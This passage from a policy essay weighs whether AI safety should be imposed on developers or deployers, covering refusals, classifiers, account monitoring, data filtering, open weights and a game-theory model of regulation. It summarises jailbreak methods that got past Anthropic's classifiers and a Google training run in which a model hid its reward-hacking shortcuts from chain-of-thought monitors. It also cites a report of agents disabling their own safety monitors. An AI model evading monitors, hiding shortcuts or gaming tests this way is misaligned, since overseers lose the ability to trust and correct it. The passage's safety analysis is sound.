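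Sometimes the deployer can supply the missing context. A hospital knows its assistant is for booking appointments, so it can have the assistant decline everything else, even if the hospital knows little about the model's hidden weaknesses. But when an attacker buys access directly from the developer, there is no deployer to impose such limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor limited their argument mainly to misuse and thought it applied less strongly to bias, accidents and similar failures. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further, calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. It draws on the safety researcher Leveson's view that claims about software safety are meaningless without the system in which the software operates. For many safety-critical settings, it suggests using simpler models that engineers can analyse. This is good advice for designing a hospital drug pump, but it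 doesn't help the developer of a model already on sale to millions of people decide what to do.

### What it costs to refuse everyone

Narayanan and Kapoor allowed some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they thought it important to train models to refuse to produce it. They also made an exception for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They had originally listed intimate images made without consent, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture consented. They also said that many developers reasonably refuse to generate any nude images, because this inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

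A developer doesn't always need to know the context of a request. It can refuse every request of a certain kind if the harm this prevents outweighs the value of the honest uses lost. Suppose one in 10,000 requests of some kind comes from an attacker. Refusing them all is worthwhile if refusing the attacker prevents more than 9,999 times as much harm as refusing one honest user causes. That wouldn't be true of marketing emails, partly because an attacker could easily write one without help, but it could be true of detailed instructions for making a virus more lethal.

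Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend setting such limits deliberately. They distinguish alignment, which trains a model to follow human intentions and values and often depends on context, from "capability control", which forbids certain behaviour in every context. They would not let a model give anyone detailed guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. Attackers often get around context-sensitive rules by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. Under an absolute rule that excuse would not work, but the model would also refuse scientists with a good reason to ask.

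Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it or the setting where people use it. He thought their essay made several important points, but that blanket statements excluding either kind of intervention were unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and aligning models are not useless, and O'Keefe accepted that many safeguards belong outside the model. They disagree mainly because Narayanan and Kapoor start by assuming that defences against misuse belong primarily outside the model, whereas O'Keefe would decide case by case.

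Developers can still be responsible for defences outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also thought developers had a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful use, since they profit from beneficial use. Their argument is a reason to rely less on what a developer does in training and more on the service it runs, but it doesn't support a16z's view that the law should generally target users and leave developers alone.

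### Filtering the training data

A developer can filter its training data without knowing anything about future users, because it only has to decide what the model shouldn't learn. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that removing harmful examples from the data can be ten times as effective as defences added after training at preventing people from later retraining a model for harm.

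Filtering training data works better for some subjects than for others. According to Casper and colleagues, several experiments have greatly reduced what models know about dangerous biology by filtering out broad areas of science. Filtering has not produced lasting safeguards against toxic language or on very narrow scientific topics, and one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss found filtering ineffective. Hacking knowledge is especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer may also not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

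Casper and colleagues were unsure whether larger models would need increasingly extensive filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested a method that filters individual tokens (words or parts of words) and found that it became more effective as models grew, which gives some reason for optimism. Safeguards added after training, by contrast, leave the unwanted ability in the underlying model, where an attacker may be able to recover it.

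Even with a good filter, a model may work out dangerous facts from harmless ones, and it can still use dangerous material that somebody pastes into a conversation. The filter also denies knowledge to all users, vaccine researchers as well as terrorists.

### Training the model to refuse

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies directly to trained refusals, because these depend on the information available to the model in the conversation. The developer trains the model on examples of requests it should decline and relies on it to recognise similar ones. Siddiqui and colleagues explain that the model may generalise too broadly from these examples and refuse harmless requests. They add that this training mostly suppresses an ability rather than removing it.

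One case in Anthropic's report shows both the value and the weakness of refusals. A group in Iran was using Claude to build software for spying on people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests, though this figure covers only one campaign and isn't a general success rate. Its safeguards were less consistent when the group split the project into ordinary-looking tasks across smaller sessions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

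Models can also fail to refuse when the harm is obvious. Bengio and colleagues describe a project in which members of the public submitted more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Some researchers have found that chatbots are more likely to behave harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data. Developers train models to resist known attacks, but attackers then find new ones.

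### Classifiers on questions and answers

A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks messages for forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), all Anthropic employees, tested several versions at the company. These classifiers check for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the question and another that read the answer on its own. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question through harmless text, or by having the model answer in code words that made sense only when read with the question. The researchers replaced both classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. They then asked testers to find a single method that would make the protected model answer eight questions about such weapons. They counted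 an attack as high-risk if, on more than five of the questions, it obtained at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Testers found 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 on the new one. The rate fell by about half, but two attacks are too few to rule out luck as part of the reason. The result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that context matters, but it also shows that a developer already has some of that context from the conversation and can make better use of it.

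The new classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the old pair. The researchers reduced this by running a light check on all traffic and passing only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding classifier. In the final version, the first check uses signals from the model's internal calculations, which adds almost no computation. This version needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of the new classifier alone. The original system had increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23%. If that figure also applied to the old pair in this test, the final version would add roughly 1%.

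Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final version, and none found a way to get answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. When the researchers ran it silently on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while the original system had refused 0.38%. The 0.05% includes any harmful exchanges it caught, so the share of harmless exchanges it would wrongly refuse can't be higher. But this is an average over all users, and biologists probably set off the classifier far more often than people asking for recipes.

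Expert testers working outside the paid programme still found methods that defeated an intermediate version of the classifier on all the questions, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Attackers who get past the classifier may receive worse advice, because some disguises make the model less capable. With two of the disguises that worked against the old system, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage.

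The second key update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), however, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, so a safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts may still fail against a persistent attacker. Bengio and colleagues show that the update's figures come from developers' tests of prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack described earlier, so they don't directly measure how often models help with weapons.

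### Monitoring accounts

Narayanan and Kapoor thought misuse was far easier to detect by reviewing an account's history than by judging each request as it arrives. An investigator can read hundreds of messages, take time over them and connect them to an attack that has already happened. The risk of suspension or prosecution may also deter some people. In 2024 they noted that there was no reliable evidence of how well this approach worked, because developers published so little about it.

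Anthropic's report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid its goals and split the work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Safeguards on individual requests stopped many of them but not all. Anthropic's investigators worked out what the group was doing and banned its accounts, but by then it had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that didn't need Claude.

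Detection also came late in Mali, where a customer used Claude to design a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the customer's design work, but the finished system kept running because it used AI models on local computers.

Even a long record of a person's activity may not reveal what they intend. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning biological research efforts in 30 days of activity, but could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm. The people in the cases it described in detail were working scientists. Monitoring can show that somebody is studying how a virus evades the immune system, but that research could lead to a vaccine or a weapon.

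Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases of misuse, so they don't indicate what share of misuse it detects. Monitoring also requires the developer to keep and examine customers' conversations, so some business customers resist it.

### Identity checks and restricted release

Users can easily invent the context a model asks for. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user designing an anti-torpedo weapon for a Chinese defence manufacturer claimed to work for a supplier to the US defence industry. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) therefore proposes checking who users are and where they work, and having the model answer sensitive questions only for those with a suitable affiliation. For example, a qualified virologist could get help that the model would refuse to give an unverified user.

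This addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's problem more directly than better refusals would, because it gives the system information that is difficult to fake. But the evidence so far is mostly about how people avoid the checks. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A classifier blocked the request. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was linked to a military research institute, so a proper check of their employer would have been useful.

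The request had come through an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and passed refused questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later returned under new identities. Attackers can also use a real customer's identity. In a separate hacking case, an attacker accessed AI services for roughly three weeks with credentials stolen from a company.

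Developers can limit the damage from such failures by restricting who gets their strongest models. Business Standard also describes a scientist who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers kept the scientist from using its more capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited help. This result is promising, but it is a single case, and the estimate is Anthropic's own.

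Restrictions also affect people who defend computer systems. When Claude Fable detects a question about cybersecurity, it passes the question to a less capable model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*.

### How much risk a model adds

Refusing a request prevents harm only if the person can't easily get the same help elsewhere, so Narayanan and Kapoor wanted developers and governments to assess marginal risk. In 2024 they and other researchers judged that open models added little cybersecurity risk from automatically finding software flaws, but substantial risk of people making intimate images of others without consent.

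The judgement about cybersecurity is now out of date. Anthropic says that its Claude Mythos Preview model can find and exploit software flaws at a level approaching the most skilled human researchers. Even its weaker, generally available models helped lone criminals run campaigns against many victims, work that would have taken several skilled people a year earlier. In one break-in, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Narayanan and Kapoor had wanted early warning if AI became able to automate an attack from the first phishing email to hiding the evidence, and several of the 2026 cases come close to that. However, Anthropic itself judged how much its models had helped, and it had no comparable group of attackers working without AI.

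The evidence on biology is less clear. According to the 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, three leading developers added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people create biological weapons. Anthropic, which took such a step with Claude Opus 4, called its decision precautionary.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its 2025 models had been well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could no longer give that assurance about its current models, according to WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the findings before publication, told The New York Times that they were real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI (*Anthropic says it blocked possible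 efforts to build biological weapons*).

Narayanan and Kapoor were probably right in 2024 that AI added little risk in biology, but nobody can safely assume that the added risk is still low. Models now help plan studies and interpret experiments, which is closer to the practical work that Narayanan and Kapoor considered the real obstacle. Their argument about context still stands, since a model can't reliably tell a vaccine researcher from someone planning an attack. But the more harm a request could do, the more honest requests it is worth refusing in order to block it. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff when it restricted a wide range of biological questions in its newest models.

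Such choices hinder researchers, sometimes for little benefit. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist describes how one model refused to help with a vaccine, and DeepSeek's model then helped design the parts that the immune system would recognise. The scientist supports biosecurity safeguards but asks what a refusal achieves if it only sends users to another system. The intermediary platform in the chikungunya case also exploited the difference between companies' safeguards. One developer's strict safeguards are much more valuable if its competitors have them too.

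Someone whom a general-purpose model refuses can also turn to specialised tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. A developer could cite these tools as evidence that its own model adds little risk, but the tools' availability also makes it more important to know whether a general-purpose model can help a beginner use them.

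Marginal risk can also be misleading when developers measure it one release at a time, because small increases can accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If ten models appear in succession and each adds 10% to the existing risk, each developer could say that its own model made little difference, but the final risk would be about 2.6 times the original. A regulator could avoid this problem by comparing each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with its latest competitor.

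### What published weights change

Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its safeguards with enough fine-tuning, and the developer's classifiers, account monitoring and identity checks don't apply to downloaded copies. Of the safeguards described above, only data filtering offers much lasting protection once the weights are public, and further training on the filtered-out material can weaken that too.

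Casper and colleagues report that developers and hobbyists have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Even the exceptions Narayanan and Kapoor allowed are therefore difficult to enforce in an open-weight model.

Testing before release is more important for these models, and it has to include versions that testers have deliberately altered. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Such tests cover only the changes testers think of, and the developer can't withdraw the model if someone later finds a more effective change. Rules for firms that modify models could help with companies a regulator can identify,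 but not with anonymous users.

Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. In early 2026, the best open-weight models were estimated to be less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a developer that blocks dangerous help today may delay access to it by only about a year, unless developers of open-weight models filter their data or withhold their models. A year could still be valuable if vaccine makers and software companies used it to prepare.

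Whether developers should hold back the weights is a separate question. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons might cause around 100,000 deaths a year on average, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. It still concludes that the benefits of release would outweigh the harms, because open models would reduce larger dangers later, especially loss of control over AI. It does not actively recommend release, however, because the expected death toll is large and the benefits are uncertain. The estimate is one writer's judgement, but the paper shows that someone can expect very serious harm from open weights and still not favour keeping them closed.

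## Whether deployers can make up for what developers leave out

Deployers can limit the damage a flawed model does. They usually know the context of a request, while the developer often doesn't and so can't judge it. If deployers made full use of that knowledge, they might prevent most harm even when the developer had done little, and the case for binding duties on developers would be much weaker. But many deployers don't yet limit the damage, even careful ones can't see some flaws, and a rule that applies only to deployers can give developers a reason to do less.

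### What deployers do best

Safety engineers traditionally start from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, and work back to the faults that might cause it. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump that delivers a drug at the wrong rate. The hospital can do the same for its appointment assistant. One hazard is that a patient with chest pain gets an appointment three weeks away. The model might have missed the symptom, the patient might have described it in an unusual way, or the calendar might have had no urgent slots. People who know the clinic are best placed to list these hazards and their causes, and they control many of the remedies. Developers expect them to do this. Google's *Safety guidance* tells firms that build on its Gemini models that they are responsible for knowing their users and the harm their applications may cause.

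Limits on permissions, such as keeping a booking assistant out of medical records, are especially useful because they work even if nobody knows what is wrong with the model. But the assistant has to be able to enter bookings, so it can enter wrong ones. A firm that wants an agent to do more work has to grant it more access, so this control protects the firm less.

The hospital can also test the assistant on its own cases, such as 500 past requests with the names removed. If a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence. So if the assistant handled all 500 requests correctly, and they were typical, its error rate would probably be below 0.6%. The developer couldn't run this test because it doesn't have the requests. But the hospital would need 30,000 trials without an error to show that errors occur less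 than once in 10,000 requests. And if only an attacker's peculiar wording triggers a flaw, ordinary requests might never reveal it.

Human review can catch errors that testing missed, provided the reviewer has time to look and can recognise a wrong answer. A receptionist, for example, can easily see that a knee patient is booked into the eye clinic. Reed and colleagues warn that reviewers may approve whatever the AI suggests without exercising independent judgement, and expect employers to prevent this through training and procedures. Review is also expensive, and a firm loses much of the benefit of an agent if a person has to approve every step.

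### How many deployers use these controls

Several 2026 surveys of organisations' controls, mostly for agents, suggest that more organisations are confident in their controls than enforce them. Global Security Mag's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* describes research by the firm EMA for Cequence, a security company. It reports that 94% of enterprises trusted that their agents didn't have excessive access, but only 33% enforced this. Only 34% checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act. Most relied on periodic reviews or on permissions they had set once and never revisited. Organisations had paused or abandoned 31% of their pilot projects, and many of these left behind working credentials that nobody was monitoring.

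Human approval is often missing too. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without a person's sign-off, but only 49% can audit everything their agents do. In a separate survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said their AI could act on its own, and 87% saw a gap in how their organisations approve and control it (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Letting an agent act alone can be reasonable for routine tasks, such as making hospital bookings, but it is harder to defend when the organisation can't later find out what the agent did.

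Some companies may be growing more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's monthly surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% allowed certain changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large fall in one month could partly reflect a different set of respondents.

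Organisations also differ in how quickly they can stop an agent that goes wrong. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers 1,754 business and government leaders. About 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and 52% monitored most or all of their agents in real time. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. In the EMA research, 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work.

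Khaleej Times' *AI adoption outpaces governance as firms deploy autonomous agents* (2026) summarises four surveys used by the company Optro and conducted between February 2025 and May 2026. The surveys found that nearly 30% of organisations had never tested for failures such as losing control of an agent. They also found that 58% of business leaders believed their controls were keeping pace with AI adoption, but only 18% had active measures to reduce the risks.

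One reason may be that nobody is clearly in charge. *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a OneTrust survey in which 47% of respondents said their organisations encouraged the use of agents with defined controls in place, and another 40% said theirs encouraged it while the controls were still developing. Only 5% said coordination and accountability were defined throughout an AI system's life. *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* (Moore, 2026) reports IBM research that also found British businesses split on where responsibility for AI lies.

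These surveys relied on managers' descriptions of their own organisations, and several sponsors sell products or advice for fixing the problems they found. EY's survey also needs careful reading. In it, 99% of organisations reported an agent problem or near miss in the past year, but this included mistakes they blocked before any harm was done, so a company whose controls worked perfectly could be among the 99%. EY didn't measure severity. Still, all the surveys found many organisations without basic controls, even though they used different samples and questions.

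EY's survey also gives some evidence that controls help. Among organisations that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of those with the full set of monitoring, detection and recovery controls stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. EY cautions that this is only a correlation. Better-run companies may both buy more controls and make fewer mistakes. The sample is also a limitation, since 6% of it is about 105 organisations.

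Deployers might improve on today's poor practice if governments required them to, as the EU will for high-risk uses from December 2027, although rules for so many companies are burdensome. The stronger argument for developer duties is that even a diligent deployer would miss some flaws.

### What a careful deployer can't see

Even a careful hospital may not know about weaknesses that the developer has already found. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent built elsewhere may tolerate certain risks more readily than its user would, and that these differences are hard to identify or correct. For example, an appointment assistant might double-book a doctor rather than leave a request unanswered. The hospital might consider the assistant efficient and not notice the problem until a busy week.

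Asking a model to explain a decision isn't a reliable solution, because its explanation can be plausible but unrelated to how it made the decision. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, often with automated monitors, for signs that the model is cheating or evading controls. Google describes such monitoring as one of its most effective techniques, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi), a review of the company's safety report.

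A mistake in training can make a model's written reasoning misleading. Developers reward a model during training for completing tasks, and the model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the work. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might write one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Google discussed this problem in October 2026 in a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and in a longer technical report. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can reduce such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

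According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often it used related terms, fell by 61% during training. But features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention them less.

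Suppose the model had taken 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, it would have taken 1,260 by the end, about 459 of them silently. Someone who relied on its reasoning to spot shortcuts would miss about four times as many as before. They would also see the model mention shortcuts less often, and might conclude that it had become more honest.

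Google could discover the problem because it had the solutions from the whole run, knew how it had set up the training, and had another run for comparison. A deployer normally receives only the finished model. The run was small and formed no part of any production model, so it doesn't show that a product on sale hides its shortcuts. Deployers can also check a model's work instead of its reasoning. If the appointment assistant marked requests as complete without booking anything, the software firm could find out by comparing its records with the calendar, but the firm would have to think of doing so.

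Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research argues that these accidents obscured how well Anthropic's models were aligned. Observers might fail to notice that a model was gaming its tests, or wrongly think its bad behaviour was unintentional. Later models could inherit the habit if the company used earlier ones to start their training. Redwood Research acknowledges that Anthropic didn't rely much on readable reasoning for the claims in its risk report, and doesn't regard the accidents as typical of the company's safety work.

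Customers may not see all of the reasoning that the developer sees. Willison noted that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, it used a smaller model to summarise their longer reasoning, though this seemed to happen quite rarely. Better documentation would help, and EU law already requires developers to supply some to firms that build on their models. But a developer can't warn customers about a training error it hasn't noticed. The developer has to find such errors through internal oversight, because nobody outside the company has the training records.

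A deployer might instead use a second model to check the first. If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. McDermid and colleagues warn of common mode failures, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. If the assistant and its checker were built on the same model, they might miss many of the same errors and together miss nearly 10%. The deployer could buy the checker from another developer, but would probably not know how far the two models' training data overlapped. McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety analysis depends on seeing the design, which is why developers do much of it themselves, under independent scrutiny.

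### How a rule for deployers can make developers do less

Developers may change how much they invest in safety when they know that the law will make their customers fix any remaining safety problems. The discussion so far has treated that investment as fixed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this possibility using a game theory model with a regulator, a developer that makes a general-purpose technology, and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. In the hospital example, the specialist would be the software firm. The same reasoning applies to a deployer that builds its own product, so "deployer" covers both here.

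The players move in this order:

1. The regulator announces minimum levels of safety, or floors: θ_G for the developer and θ_D for the deployer. Either can be zero.
2. The developer and the deployer agree how to divide the revenue. The developer will get a share δ, and the deployer the rest.
3. The developer builds the technology to a safety level β₀.
4. The deployer raises it to a final level β₁, or leaves it as it is.
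5. The product earns revenue of r for each unit of final safety, and the two divide it as agreed.

Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing. Their payoffs are:

U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1−δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁−β₀)²

U_G is the developer's payoff, which is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its safety work. U_D is the deployer's payoff, and the deployer's cost depends only on the safety it adds. The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for the developer and the deployer, respectively. Each cost grows with the square of the improvement, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost, and splitting the work equally between two companies is cheaper than having one do it all.

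The deployer moves last, so the analysis starts with its choice. Without a floor, the deployer keeps adding safety until the next small improvement would cost more than the revenue it brings in. It therefore adds (1−δ)r/2c₁, however much the developer has done. The developer can predict this, and it weighs its own cost against revenue in the same way, choosing β₀ = δr/2c₀.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies share revenue equally, so δ = 0.5. The developer contributes 0.25 to safety and the deployer adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.50. Each receives revenue of 0.25 and spends 0.0625, leaving a payoff of 0.1875. If the developer did nothing, the deployer would still add only 0.25, and the developer's payoff would fall to 0.125.

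Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.49, just below the product's current safety of 0.50, and places no floor on the developer. If the developer does nothing, the deployer has to raise safety from zero to 0.49, which costs it 0.2401 and earns it 0.245. The deployer still makes a profit of 0.0049, so it doesn't withdraw. The developer loses 0.005 of revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, which raises its payoff to 0.245. It therefore invests nothing, and final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

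That drop is small, but a weaker floor can reduce safety more. With equal shares, any floor on the deployer between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the level of the floor. Below 0.375, the floor has no effect because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety drop.

The problem is worse when the developer takes more of the revenue. When the developer's share δ is 0.8 and there are no rules, the developer invests 0.40 and the deployer adds 0.10, so safety is again 0.50. A floor of 0.31 on the deployer cuts safety to 0.31. The developer reduces its investment to about 0.06, just enough to keep the deployer from withdrawing, and its payoff rises slightly, from 0.240 to 0.244. The deployer's payoff falls from 0.09 to zero. With δ = 0.2, only floors between 0.45 and 0.50 backfire. Laufer and colleagues proved that for any fixed division of revenue that gives each company a share,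 some weak floor on the deployer will backfire.

Regulating both companies, by contrast, can raise both safety and payoffs. If they split revenue equally, a minimum safety level of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the deployer doubles final safety to 1. Each company then receives revenue of 0.5 and spends 0.25, so its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

| Rule | Developer's share of revenue | Developer's investment | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
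|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.4142 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.1250 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| None | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.2400 | 0.0900 |
| Deployer must reach 0.31 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.2443 | 0 |

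Both companies do better under the two floors, but a voluntary agreement to work that hard could fail because the deployer moves last. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the deployer could add 0.25 instead of the promised 0.5, which would raise its payoff from 0.25 to 0.3125. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never made the agreement. A law that binds both companies would prevent this. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

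These results assume that the revenue shares stay fixed. In the paper's own example with the 0.49 floor, the companies bargain after the regulator announces the rule and choose the shares that maximise their combined payoff. The developer's share then rises to 351/400, or about 88%. The developer invests 0.245, nearly as much as before, but safety still falls to 0.49, as it does with fixed shares. The deployer's payoff falls to zero because its contract is worse, whereas with fixed shares it loses by doing extra work.

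Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 versions of the game in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Rules again backfired when they were weak and fell mainly on the deployer. When only the deployer had to meet a minimum safety level, the developer tended to invest in performance alone and leave the safety work to the deployer.

### How far the result applies

A floor on the deployer can't backfire if it is at or above the level of safety the product would have had without rules, because any product that complies must be at least that safe. With equal shares, requiring the deployer alone to reach 1 produces as much safety as regulating both companies. The objection to that rule is that it benefits the developer, whose payoff rises to 0.4142, at the expense of the deployer, whose payoff falls to zero. If the floor were above 2, the companies wouldn't build the product,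 because with these costs no division of revenue would make it profitable for both.

A regulator could keep a safety floor for deployers from backfiring by setting it high enough, but it would need to know how safe products would have been without the rule, which differs between markets. Laufer and colleagues give an example with one developer and three deployers in different fields. A single floor of 1.2 for the deployers reduced safety in two of the three fields and lowered total safety. Adding a floor of 0.8 for the developer prevented this.

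The model treats safety as one number to which both companies contribute, so a deployer can make up for anything the developer leaves out if it spends enough. This describes booking errors reasonably well, since either company can reduce them, but it doesn't fit a flaw like the one in Google's training run, which a deployer might never discover however much it spent. In the model, the deployer also knows exactly how safe the technology is when it receives it, and the regulator can tell whether the final product complies. In practice, a product might pass every test the regulator sets and still have a hidden flaw. Both assumptions probably make deployers look more capable than they are.

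In another respect, the paper may exaggerate the danger of backfiring. Revenue in its model rises with safety, so both companies have a reason to invest even without rules. Customers pay for an assistant that books the right clinic, but they are less likely to pay more for a model that refuses to help strangers build weapons. If neither company would have invested in that kind of safety without rules, a weak rule for deployers can't reduce investment in it. The paper also contains no data on how developers have responded to real laws, so it shows that backfiring is possible but not that it is common.

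The proposal in Washington to let states regulate how people use AI models, but not how companies build them, would come closest to the rule that backfires, which binds only deployers. The EU is currently nearer the opposite, because it can enforce its duties on model developers while most duties on deployers of high-risk systems have yet to take effect. Binding developers first is safer in the theoretical model. If only the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5, the deployer still adds its usual 0.25 and total safety rises to 0.75. But the developer's payoff falls from 0.1875 to 0.125, which gives it a good reason to resist a rule that doesn't also bind deployers.

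## Whether developers keep adequate safeguards without being made to

A law that binds developers adds little if they would keep adequate safeguards anyway. President Trump has urged the industry to police itself, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. Whether it can do so depends on who inside each company checks the safeguards and what happens when a check would delay a launch.

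### Who checks whom inside a developer

Most listed companies, and banks especially, divide the work of managing risk among three groups. Schuett (2023) applied this Three Lines Model to AI in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The first line is the teams that make and sell the product, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second is a separate risk function, usually under a chief risk officer, which advises and challenges those teams. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports directly to the board.

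Suppose a developer wants to test how well an agent can hack. The team running the test has to keep the agent off the internet. The risk function sets the standard for isolation and can object if the team doesn't meet it. The auditors might then pick 50 recent tests and find that nobody had looked at the logs for ten. They could discover this without knowing how an agent might escape.

The board needs its own auditors because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. The chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is. The head of audit tells it how far to trust that report, which may, for instance, rest on a flawed method. Schuett gives the example of OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because some members felt he had withheld important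 information. Schuett doesn't claim that an audit function would have changed the outcome.

Internal audit can also give staff somewhere to take their concerns. An engineer may believe that a model is behaving dangerously while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who objects. Auditors don't answer to the research lead, and because they work inside the company, the engineer can show them confidential material without leaking it. Naming an officer responsible for the safety framework, as ARI wants the law to require, makes it harder for each team to assume that another team is following it.

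Schuett warns that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors, that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and that an audit could delay a release by weeks or months. When Schuett wrote in 2023 and 2024, no leading developer appeared to have an internal audit function or a chief risk officer, though some may have had them without saying so.

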